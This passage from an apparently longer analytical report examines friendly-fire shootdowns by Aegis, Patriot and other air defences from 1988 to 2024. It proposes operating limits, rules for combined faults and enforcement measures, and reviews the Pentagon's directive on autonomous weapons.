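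The dead transponder is the clearest example of a fault that no sheet at the battery could have listed. Under the procedures of the time, ground crews checked only Mode 4, and only on the ground. According to the Ministry of Defence, the head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. There is no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any IFF challenge during its mission, so such a check might well have exposed the failure hours before the aircraft's return.

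A sheet written after the event will naturally fit the event, but it also has to make sense for the batteries that shot down nobody. The specimen sheet does this less well. Probably every American battery in Iraq would have breached the limits on traffic and crew qualification, so those rows cannot identify a dangerous battery. They raise a question about how the whole force should operate. The battery that hit the Tornado also lacked a link and IFF codes, which was more unusual, and a headquarters could have used those gaps to single it out.

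### Would the sheet have prevented the shots?

No inquiry has tested such a sheet. The answers here are the author's reasoning about what would have happened with one, and they assume that the crew and their commanders would have obeyed it.

Written limits would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. Without Mode 1 codes, the battery would have been on Hold against anti-radiation missiles, and the crew would have had to call the neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters, before firing. If they had a minute to decide, they might have learned that Tornados were on their way home. Ten seconds would have been too short to find out, so they would have held fire, and the RAF Board thought a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the track. The result is the same if Postol is right that the track was false. The main doubt is that the neighbouring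 battery, using the same kind of radar, might also have identified the track as a missile.

Written limits would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown too, though this is less certain. The false tracks would have put Echo Battery on Confirm, which rules out an automatic launch. If Hawley and Riggs's sources are right, readying a launcher would then not have fired a missile, and an officer would have had to read the target's speed before any launch. That check reportedly saved the second jet. But according to Central Command, the operators grew more certain of their target, and if its apparent speed also matched a missile's, the officer might have approved the launch.

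It is doubtful whether the sheet would have saved Flight 655. At 0554Z it would have required the Vincennes to move away from the airfield or find a senior commander willing to accept the short warning time. Her superiors would very likely have accepted it, since they had already sent her north to investigate gunboats threatening merchant ships. The gunfight would then have put the ship on Hold four minutes before the airliner took off, and the obvious unit to ask was USS Sides, over which Rogers had tactical command. The captain of Sides had noted the aircraft's altitude as 11,000 feet and decided that it was no threat.

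That exchange could have saved the airliner, but there was very little time for it. Crist estimated that about four minutes passed between Rogers's first warning of a possible attacker and his decision, and that the real decision window was less than one minute. Rogers also had a duty to defend his ship, and no sensible sheet could forbid a captain to fire at an aircraft he believed was attacking. Confirm would at least have required someone to read out the true altitude, although Crowe doubted that this would have changed the result.

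### Three faults that are harmless alone

Each row of the specimen has its own limit, but the Tornado was lost because several conditions occurred together. A silent transponder matters little if headquarters can tell the battery whose aircraft it is, and a steep descent is harmless if the transponder replies. A battery without a data link can still recognise a friendly aircraft by its IFF reply, or by a flight path that looks nothing like a missile's.

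Some invented figures show how quickly the danger rises. Suppose that one aircraft in 100 has a dead transponder, one in 50 descends in a way that fits the missile criteria, and a battery's link is down one-twentieth of the time. Suppose too that the crew fire only when all three coincide. If the three are independent, the chance on any one flight is

1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/100,000

If the link fails for a whole night, each aircraft passing that battery has a one in 5,000 chance of being shot down. If planners have also drawn the return route so that every aircraft descends towards the battery, the chance rises to one in 100, and a night with 200 returning aircraft would produce two shootdowns on average. This could happen even though no single condition was worse than somebody had already accepted.

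Real faults are also less independent than this. The missing communications link may have been the reason the battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes. The failed transponder removed the protection of IFF and also made the computer more likely to classify the aircraft as a missile, because it treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of one.

The sheet therefore needs a rule for combinations. Nobody at the battery can tell when an aircraft's transponder has failed, so whoever applies the rule has to assume that the next aircraft has a failed one and check what else would protect that aircraft.

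| What the crew can check | What still protects a friend with a dead transponder | Setting for anti-radiation missile tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Link working, no aircraft descending nearby | Headquarters' picture and the aircraft's flight path | Normal |
| Link working, aircraft descending nearby | Headquarters' picture | Confirm |
| Link down, no aircraft descending nearby | The flight path | Confirm |
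| Link down, aircraft descending nearby | Nothing | Hold |

The battery that hit the Tornado was in the last row of the table. McCarthy reached a similar requirement using a method of accident analysis that looks for missing controls instead of someone to blame. He lists three hazards: a friendly aircraft is within range, the crew do not identify it as friendly, and they engage it. The first is unavoidable while aircraft and missile batteries fight in the same place, so he requires a backup means of identification. The table adds what should happen if the backup also fails.

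Nine conditions that can each be good or bad give 512 combinations, and no crew could use a table that long. A practical rule groups the conditions by what they protect against, as here, and is short enough for a tired officer to apply.

### What tight limits cost

Every restriction on the sheet gives a real attacker a better chance. The usual example is USS Stark, a frigate that an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit with two Exocet missiles on the evening of 17 May 1987. The attack killed 37 of the crew, and the ship never fired a weapon. The US Navy (2018) has released Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's 1987 investigation.

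Stark's captain learned of the aircraft almost an hour before the attack and asked the officer in charge of the combat information centre to watch it closely. At about 9.03 p.m., with the fighter 43 miles away, an operator asked permission to send it a standard warning. The officer answered, "No, wait". He expected the fighter to pass no closer than about 11 miles, and the watch had begun collecting data for a required report. At 9.05 the fighter turned towards the ship, but nobody noticed. It launched the first Exocet at about 9.07, and the crew sent their first radio warning a minute later. The missile hit at about 9.09.

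The ship was not ready to fire. Its automatic close-in gun was in standby mode, and the gun's operator had left the room. Nobody was operating the weapons console, and when an officer went to take it over, he found the ship's second-in-command sitting there.

An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that strict rules of engagement, meant to avoid a diplomatic incident, justified keeping the gun in a manual setting. Captain Glenn Brindel had said that it was in manual and that there was no time to switch it to automatic. Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* replied that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual. Sharp's finding that it was in stand-by may explain why it did not.

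The rules are hard to blame, since the orders in force stated that "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons, properly used, could have defended her without taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Stark is therefore good evidence of the danger of not firing, but much weaker evidence against written limits. Her crew had permission to defend themselves but were not ready to do so. An operating envelope should therefore also set minimum levels of readiness. For example, it could require that once an armed aircraft comes within 50 miles, the weapons console has an operator and the close-in gun is out of stand-by.

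The attack on the Stark also influenced what happened to Flight 655. Crowe wrote that commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules clarifying their authority to act against hostile intent, and that briefings stressed they need not wait to be shot at. This was a reasonable response to the loss of 37 sailors, but it also made it more likely that a ship would mistakenly fire at a harmless aircraft, as the Vincennes did fourteen months after the Stark was attacked.

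### The missiles that got through in 2003

Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in 2003, and Patriot crews engaged nine of them. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* gives the responsible Army command's account of the other fourteen. Four were out of range of any battery, and one exploded soon after launch. The command did not fully explain why crews did not engage the remaining nine, though it implied that at least three were heading somewhere harmless. The article also cites a Central Command spokeswoman, who said crews had let six ballistic missiles go because of where they were predicted to land. There is no sign that holding fire on those missiles led to any harm.

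The cruise missiles, by contrast, were aimed at places full of people, and no Patriot stopped them. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriots* on Military.com, says two Seersuckers flew too low for Patriot's radar to detect. One landed outside Camp Commando in Kuwait on 20 March, and the other landed just offshore from a Kuwait City shopping mall on 29 March. They did minimal damage and caused two minor injuries.

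In those cases the radar never detected the missiles, so no written limit held the crews back. But narrow criteria could also miss missiles like these. A cruise missile stays under power, manoeuvres and flies low, so it can look like an aircraft, and criteria wide enough to catch it would also catch more aircraft. Two minor injuries are a small harm to accept in order to avoid that. But the harm would have been much greater if the first missile had landed inside the camp, and the Army command warned that continued attacks might have forced it to change its tactics.

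Checks also take time. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi rocket. By Bertuccelli's timings, about 50 of those seconds would remain for the officer's checks and the interceptor's flight. That leaves the officer time to read a speed from the console, but perhaps not to call a distant headquarters.

Asking for a second sensor has a similar drawback. An Army slide that Postol reproduces allowed about 20 seconds to detect the launch of an Al Hussein, a longer-range missile, and about 70 more to analyse and broadcast the warning. The Al Hussein flew for six or seven minutes, so a crew could reasonably wait for that. But *Operation Iraqi Freedom* warned that Patriot would probably be the only system to detect the shorter-range missiles, and reported that early warnings had failed to arrive over two of the networks meant to carry them. A crew that held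 fire until someone else confirmed the launch might have let a real missile land. The specimen therefore exempts ballistic missiles from the Hold for missing IFF codes.

### Narrower criteria, a stricter mode or withdrawal

A commander who finds that a limit has been breached can narrow what the computer classifies as a target, require a person to approve each shot, or stop using the weapon. The table gives estimates, again counterfactual, of what each measure would have done in Iraq.

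| Measure | Tornado | F/A-18 | The nine ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably saved | No effect | All still engaged |
| Officer checks and approves each shot | Uncertain, since the crew chose to fire | Probably saved | Most still engaged, with the FROG-7s at greatest risk |
| Withdrawal | Saved | Saved | None engaged |

Narrower criteria have the fewest drawbacks of these options when the threat is well known. They take no extra time and leave the defence against ballistic missiles untouched. The RAF Board wanted them based on the known threat from Iraq, so they depend on good intelligence. A missile that nobody knew Iraq had might no longer fit the criteria. Narrower criteria would also have done little about interference that made an aircraft look like a ballistic missile, and tightening the ballistic criteria enough to exclude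 such a track could have excluded real missiles. Somebody also has to understand the settings well enough to change them safely, and according to the Army's own paper, few people did.

A stricter mode is better suited to faults that nobody has explained. Commanders in Kuwait did not know why false tracks were appearing, so they could not have written criteria to exclude them. An officer can check a track's speed without knowing why the track appeared, but this works only if he has information to check, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none.

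In a stricter mode, a missile can land while the officer is still checking. Checks would have saved Lieutenant White, but suppose they had also let one of the nine missiles through. Whether that would have been a better outcome depends on where the missile fell. It clearly would have been if the missile fell on empty desert, but it may not have been if it fell on a crowded camp. A commander could therefore require checks everywhere except at a few named sites, and accept in writing that fire at those sites will be automatic.

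Withdrawal is the only measure certain to prevent a shootdown, but it also appears to have the worst trade-off. It would have saved three airmen and let nine missiles through to areas that the Army had chosen to defend. If those missiles had killed more than three people in total, withdrawal would have led to more deaths than it prevented. Nobody knows what they would have hit, but a single strike on a barracks would have killed more than three.

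The case for withdrawal is much stronger when it covers one battery or one kind of target. If the battery that hit the Tornado had lost only its permission to fire at anti-radiation missiles, it could still have engaged every ballistic missile. It would have risked its radar, though the HARM that the F-16 pilot fired a day later disabled an antenna and killed no one. Losing the radar would also have left troops without cover until a replacement arrived, unless the neighbouring battery could protect them. The published accounts do not say whether that battery's missiles could reach far enough.

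## Enforcing the limits, and whether the repairs held

A commander can narrow the firing criteria or require an officer to approve each shot, but crews still have to comply when a missile seems to be coming at them. In 2003, the order to keep Patriot launchers on standby depended on an officer remembering, in such a moment, that his batteries were in automatic mode.

The table ranks the means of enforcement, from those that depend least on memory under stress to those that depend on it most.

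| Means | What someone must remember when a target appears | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software that blocks a launch | Nothing | The data behind the rule are missing or wrong, or the rule stops a shot at a real attacker |
| A mode that higher headquarters has locked | Nothing at the battery, but headquarters must know which mode it has set | The link fails, or nobody unlocks the mode in time |
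| Airspace corridors away from the weapon | Little, if planners drew them well | An aircraft strays, or has to land near the weapon |
| Orders | The order, and how it applies to this target | The crew forget it, misread it or never receive it |
| Training | A whole skill | The practice left out this situation |

The ranking of the last two is debatable, because a crew under stress may be more likely to follow a habit they have drilled many times than an order they have read once.

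The Aegis computers of 1988 already had a simple check of the first kind. When an officer on the Vincennes pressed "engage" before choosing a weapon, the computer prompted him to select one. Engineers could have added a similar prompt to confirm whether the target was climbing or descending.

A measure can rank high in the table and still fail. Software that blocked every shot at an aircraft answering Mode 4 would not have saved Flight 655, which had no Mode 4 equipment, or the Tornado, whose transponder did not reply.

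### What changed after 1988

Defense Secretary Carlucci approved the Vincennes investigation on 19 August 1988, less than seven weeks after the shootdown. His memorandum sent it to the Secretary of the Navy "for action consistent with the recommendations", according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The report that includes the memorandum is too early to show what the Navy then did.

The easiest repair was to the order that made crews label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General Crist had said he would have it corrected. He probably did, since he had the authority and only needed to send the ships a message, but the investigation closed before anyone could confirm the change. Even with a corrected order, the crew would still have faced the harder problem of identifying an airliner within a few minutes.

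The display changes had more potential. If the large screens had shown that Flight 655 was climbing, Captain Rogers would not have had to remember to check a small readout or ask for the altitude. The Navy paid for research on displays, but eight years after the shootdown Morrison and colleagues were still working on a prototype. The Navy may have made a smaller change in the meantime, such as adding an arrow beside each aircraft's symbol, but neither the prototype research nor the investigation confirms this.

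Coordination with civil air traffic control belongs with the corridors in the table because most of the work is done before an attack. The tower at Bandar Abbas knew that Flight 655 was leaving late. A routine way of passing on late departures would have given the Vincennes crew better information than a printed timetable. The published documents show that the Navy recognised the problem, but they do not show that ships began receiving this information routinely.

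The research on crews under stress is therefore the only one of these repairs that the evidence clearly shows the Navy carried out. The research was worthwhile, but it could not prevent a launch until someone used the findings to change equipment or training.

### Transponder checks and cockpit warnings

The RAF Board of Inquiry into the loss of the Tornado made twelve recommendations, and the head of Strike Command added three. He wanted the IFF check after take-off, a modification to the Tornado so that any kind of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning, and closer liaison over the use of airspace. In May 2004, fourteen months after the shootdown, the Ministry of Defence said the recommendations were "currently being implemented".

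The check and the warning complement each other. The check depends on an aircrew and a controller remembering to do it, but they do it soon after take-off, when they are under less pressure than a battery crew with a missile symbol on the screen. The warning can catch a fault that develops later in the flight, which the check cannot, and the aircrew don't have to remember to look for it. After a warning, they would still have to follow the procedure for flying without IFF, and the Board had found the instructions for that procedure misleading.

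Neither repair changed the Patriot batteries themselves. The British could fix their own aircraft and help to redraw the routes, but the Americans controlled the classification criteria and the rules for self-defence. The Board recommended sending its full report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did. If the criteria stayed as broad, another aircraft whose transponder did not reply would have faced much the same danger.

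### The PDB-6 test

The Army's main technical repair was a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. The Army also used the software's operational test to try a different way of deciding when to fire.

Until then, two people in a battery's control van had shared the handling of engagements with the battalion's coordination centre. The Army now added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the trial, compares it to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. This larger team would take over the firing decisions if the trial showed that it understood the air picture better than the existing crews and could still decide in time.

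Adding people improves a decision only if at least one of them has the job of checking what the others say. The Vincennes, an Aegis ship, had a full combat information centre, and its crew still passed a false altitude to the captain.

Preparation for the test ran from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The soldiers completed the scheduled training, but individuals and crews did not reach the required level. Hawley's team found that the training gave too little attention to fighting an air battle, set inadequate standards and gave the crews poor feedback. His team had already described most of these weaknesses to the Army.

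During the test, simulated fratricides were "still all-too-frequent", and so were the conditions that lead to them. Tracks disappeared, the system matched tracks with the wrong objects, and units lost their network connections. Hawley doesn't count the mistakes or the friendly aircraft involved, so readers can't calculate a rate to compare with the war's.

Because the crews were so poorly trained, this was a hollow test in Hawley's sense, and it does not prove that PDB-6 was worse than the old software or that the Fire Coordination Center was a bad idea. But the test planners had made the test easier by rewriting many events to work around the crews' weaknesses, so the mistakes that persisted are more worrying than they would have been in a harder test.

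The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The Army could reasonably have improved the training before fielding the software, or limited what crews could do with it until they were ready. Instead, according to Hawley, his team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, in which the Army fields equipment on the promise of later repairs. The request for the release mostly left out the training and human-performance problems.

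The air-defence school worked on new training, and one battalion tried it in a demonstration that Hawley calls a tentative first step. He also expected better preparation for tests of later software builds. But the commands responsible for training still did not have to respond to test findings, so the Army was better organised to fix the computer than to train the crews on whom its safe use depended.

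### Patriot crews in 2017

Ten years later, Hawley thought the most important change was perhaps that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. The Army had added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch and had put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses. Instructors now taught soldiers how to query the system about a doubtful track, a check that Alpha Battery's officers reportedly used when they held fire on the second F/A-18.

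The courses had not become much longer, however, and most of the new material had been added to old lessons. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient at managing an air battle. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script in ways crews had not practised. This suggests that some crews had learned the 2003 cases without learning to handle unfamiliar ones.

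In 2017 the Air Force also still held the authority to approve Patriot shots, as it had since the F/A-18 was lost. This is the strongest of the American repairs, but Hawley describes no device that stops a battery from firing without approval, so it relies on soldiers remembering and obeying the order. In 2003 the same restriction had effectively taken Patriot out of the war. The Air Force could avoid that by approving shots at some targets or in some places in advance, but each such permission returns part of the decision to the battery.

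Hawley is well placed to judge, but he is not neutral, since he had recommended training reforms that the Army only partly adopted. His 2017 essay is now nine years old and gives no error rates, so it is a better guide to what crews had been taught than to how often they would make mistakes today.

### Mode 5 and the newer command system

Two technical changes have since altered what a battery's crew can know. American and allied forces have replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF. The Army has also begun fielding the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects different radars and launchers through one network. In 2007, Hawley mentioned plans for such a system.

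Mode 5 makes a friendly reply harder to fake and can also carry the aircraft's position. The position could help a crew match a reply to the right track, which was the difficulty with the stray Mode 2 reading on the Vincennes. But a transponder without power still cannot reply, in Mode 5 or in Mode 4, and airliners do not carry the encrypted equipment.

IBCS addresses the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado. A crew who can see tracks from several radars may notice when one radar classifies an object as a missile and another classifies it as an aircraft, and they have a better chance of recognising a false track caused by interference. These advantages depend on the network working and on the computers matching the tracks correctly, and both had gone wrong in the PDB-6 test. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the programmes for Patriot's successors were repeating an old mistake by leaving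 most of the serious evaluation until little of the design could still be changed.

Neither change is a software block. Both give the crew better evidence, and someone still has to notice when the evidence is missing.

### USS Gettysburg

An incident at sea showed the weakness of relying on such evidence. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ships had been fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking shipping and warships there. The first missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft, moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet, and nobody was killed.

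The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. They had reason to expect one, since the carrier's group shot down two such missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

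The problems began before the jets took off. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and had rejoined it three days before the shots. Her crew was responsible for the group's air defence but took no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that planners had not sent the air-defence briefing to every unit, and that the responsible commander had not fully approved it. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised Captain Justin Hodges of the Gettysburg, who called his superiors to voice concern.

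The ship's means of recognising friendly aircraft were also failing. Link 16, the data network that ships and fighters use to share positions and identities, was down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks. The IFF equipment sometimes displayed old replies, failed to match replies with the tracks that ships shared, or failed to display "M5 video", which presumably means Mode 5 replies. Sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working.

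Other sources of information were limited too. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. Observers aboard the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two Super Hornets were labelled "unknown".

A hypothetical example shows why an unreported IFF fault is so dangerous. Suppose there are ten friendly jets for every missile, missiles never reply, and working equipment displays 99 per cent of friendly replies. A track with no reply is then 91 per cent likely to be a missile. If a fault cuts the share of friendly replies displayed to 70 per cent, that likelihood falls to 25 per cent. The operator sees the same blank on the screen in both cases, so he can't know which figure applies unless the fault is reported.

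The ship fired the missiles within about a minute of each other. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. An order that took two minutes would still have come too late for the first two jets, though it might have mattered to a third, which the Gettysburg had targeted but did not fire on.

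The table compares the case with the earlier shootdowns.

| | Flight 655, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18F, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | A fighter | An anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile | An anti-ship cruise missile |
| IFF | A stray reply misled the crew | The aircraft's equipment had probably failed, unknown to its crew | Not known | The ship's equipment was faulty, unknown to the watch |
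| Data links | Working, apart from a short gap | Missing | Working as far as the coordination centre | Unreliable for weeks |
| Planning | A timetable, but no news of the late departure | A route drawn without regard to Patriot | Navy jets passed within reach of batteries | The ship took no part in planning the strike |
| Decision to fire | The captain | The battery crew | Probably automatic, after an order to ready the launchers | The captain |

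The Tornado shootdown is the closest match. In both cases, an IFF fault that nobody at the scene knew about combined with a poor data link and a return flight that the missile crews had not helped to plan. The 2024 fault was on the ship, not the aircraft, so neither British repair to the Tornado's IFF would necessarily have revealed it. A controller checking the jets after take-off could have received perfect replies while the Gettysburg failed to display them.

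Corridors also protect aircraft less in this setting. Planners in Kuwait could have moved a return route away from a battery, but a cruiser defending a carrier has to stay close to where the aircraft land.

### Who the Navy blamed, and what it repaired

The investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that they found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything he could have known. They also criticised the crew for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. Hodges left the ship early in 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him of his post, while The Washington Times (2025) reports that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not state whether he was dismissed.

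The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. Because it does not mention the faulty IFF or Link 16, someone who read only the summary would think the error was almost entirely human.

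Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. They also announced fifteen training initiatives. The software repair is more dependable than the training because it does not rely on an operator's memory to make a friendly reply appear on the screen. But it restores information that the crew should have had all along. The published accounts do not describe a rule that would stop or delay a launch if the IFF failed again.

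Newer equipment had not prevented the combination of faults. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the Gettysburg was the first ship of her class to complete a modernisation that improved her air defences. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the group from its equipment and its level of skill. The specimen sheet's rule for combinations was meant to catch this problem, since an IFF fault, a weak link and a crew new to the group could each have seemed acceptable to the officer responsible for it.

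The specimen limits would have helped only if someone had reported the faults. Testing the IFF on a known friendly aircraft at the start of each watch might have exposed them. Commanders could then have required a call to the carrier before each shot, or given another ship's crew the job of coordinating air defence, but they could not simply have told the Gettysburg's crew to hold fire against cruise missiles while the Houthis were launching them.

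### Kuwait and Denmark

Two later cases have official accounts, but neither explains much. On 1 March 2026, during the American attacks on Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* quotes a Central Command statement that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident and that an investigation was under way.

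According to the statement, Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, so the Kuwaitis had to distinguish friendly fighters from several kinds of threat at once. The statement doesn't identify the weapon or the cause, so it would be wrong to count the three jets as evidence about Patriot or automatic fire. It is also unclear whether the Kuwaitis made one mistake that affected all three aircraft or three separate mistakes.

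On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers protecting Ukrainian pilots at the Borris firing range shot at what they believed was a drone, possibly while an airliner was passing overhead. Flight-tracking data showed the airliner at 2,800 metres. The military first said the soldiers had fired about ten minutes after it passed, at an object only 150 to 200 metres up, but witnesses disputed the timing and the defence minister ordered a new report. Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, a Romanian account based on AFP, says that, according to the revised report, the shots came earlier than first stated and might have coincided with the airliner's passage.

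This was not a shootdown, and nothing in the account suggests that a computer chose the target. It is relevant here mainly because the first official account gave the wrong time, and a force that cannot establish when its soldiers fired will have difficulty learning what they fired at. Investigators of the Vincennes could use the ship's tapes to correct the crew's memories, but the Patriot battalion in Karbala had no working recorders.

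### What a recurrence proves

The loss of the Super Hornet proves that the repairs since 1988 and 2003 did not make this kind of mistake impossible. It also shows that an air-defence crew can still go into action without knowing that their main means of identifying friendly aircraft is broken. But a single shootdown is poor evidence of how well any particular repair worked.

One reason is that a good repair can still be followed by another accident. Suppose that a force would have lost two friendly aircraft in a campaign on average, and that a repair removes 90 per cent of the risk. The average falls to 0.2, and the chance of at least one loss is

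1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

Even though the repair has prevented nine out of ten losses, the chance of at least one loss over five such campaigns is about 63 per cent.

One event also gives little evidence of whether the risk has risen or fallen. The two shots from the Gettysburg had the same causes and came about a minute apart, so they are best counted as one event. For a count of one, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 expected events, a more than 200-fold range. More than 30 American warships took part in the sustained fighting in the region, but the Navy's published accounts do not give the number of friendly flights that passed within reach of their missiles, which is needed to estimate a false-engagement rate.

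The Gettysburg case also cannot show whether the Patriot repairs worked, because the ship had none of them. It is weak evidence even about the Aegis displays that Crowe wanted to improve. A display showing that Flight 655 was climbing would have contradicted the Vincennes crew's belief that it was diving to attack. But a jet coming in to land on a carrier does descend towards the ships, so the same display might have made it look more like a missile.

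The PDB-6 test is stronger evidence that the repair was incomplete, although nobody died in it. It involved the same weapon, the same kinds of fault, and crews preparing to use software that the Army had built in response to the 2003 losses. If testers deliberately gave those crews difficult situations, mistakes would be more frequent than in war. But the test would still show which situations the crews could not yet handle, and the Army could have forbidden automatic fire in those situations until crews handled them correctly in a later test.

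## What the rules on autonomous weapons require of operating conditions

The Army ran the PDB-6 test under a long-standing requirement for "positive human control" of automated air defences. According to Hawley, nobody clearly defined the phrase, and officials could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. The Pentagon's current policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, is more specific. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the revision kept the basic structure and substance of the original.

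On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered an update of the rules within 90 days and a review every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check. The Pentagon may have updated the rules without announcing it, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

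### Testing, retesting and limits of time and place

The table sets the needs that the shootdowns revealed against the requirements of the 2023 directive.

| What the shootdowns call for | What the directive requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate measured in the traffic present | Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, in keeping with the harm an unintended engagement could do | The highest acceptable error rate, and how many harmless aircraft a test must include |
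| New tests when conditions change | New tests after changes to the weapon, including changes through machine learning | Whether an unchanged weapon needs new tests in busier airspace |
| Limits on where and when the weapon fires | Engagements within the time, area and other operational constraints that commanders intend; otherwise the weapon must stop or get further input from an operator | What those constraints should be |
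| Controls that do what the operator intends | Displays that trained operators readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Whether a crew can follow the procedures under attack |
| Use within tested conditions | Commanders use the weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and operator training | How commanders learn what the tests found |

Limits on time and area matter most for a weapon that searches for targets by itself, such as a drone circling over a battlefield. They would have done little to prevent the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, because the missiles struck soon after launch and in airspace the crews were defending. The requirement for clear controls is more relevant to the F/A-18 loss because, if Hawley is right, an officer readied the launchers without realising that the system would then fire.

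The rule on retesting has a gap that matters for Patriot, because the risk could rise without a software change. The duty to use a weapon consistently with its testing partly fills that gap. In 2003 it would have given commanders a reason to ask about the tests, which had revealed misclassified tracks. But commanders could not have judged whether 41,000 friendly sorties were consistent with the testing without a written limit on traffic, like the one in the specimen sheet.

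The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the new update, defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions" and robustness as the ability to maintain performance even "outside intended operating conditions". Testers cannot measure either until someone has stated the conditions. The memorandum also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego (2026), a US senator, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks and asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons.

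It is difficult to tell how closely weapons programmes follow the existing policy. A Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss reviews of particular weapons when reporters asked, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A GAO audit of October 2026 offers some evidence on related practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines in question come from a 2021 memo, not from the directive. Still, without monitoring, anyone would be unlikely to notice when a system began to meet conditions its testers had never tried.

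### The exemption for defence against sudden attacks

The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's categories depend on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Patriot fits the description of a supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode, where it selects and engages targets unless an operator stops it, but not in semi-automatic mode. The Vincennes crew fired manually, so their use of Aegis in 1988 would not have counted as autonomous either. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that people often confuse such categories.

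Senior Pentagon leaders review some autonomous weapons twice in addition to the usual checks, once before the weapon enters the acquisition process and again before its use, according to War on the Rocks. The 2023 directive still does not require these reviews for supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Patriot and the automatic modes of Aegis belong to this class. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the exemptions, which cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.

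In the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the exemption covered the defence of installations and platforms with people in them. The 2023 revision extended it to the defence of drones and robotic vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made an armed robot easier to develop.

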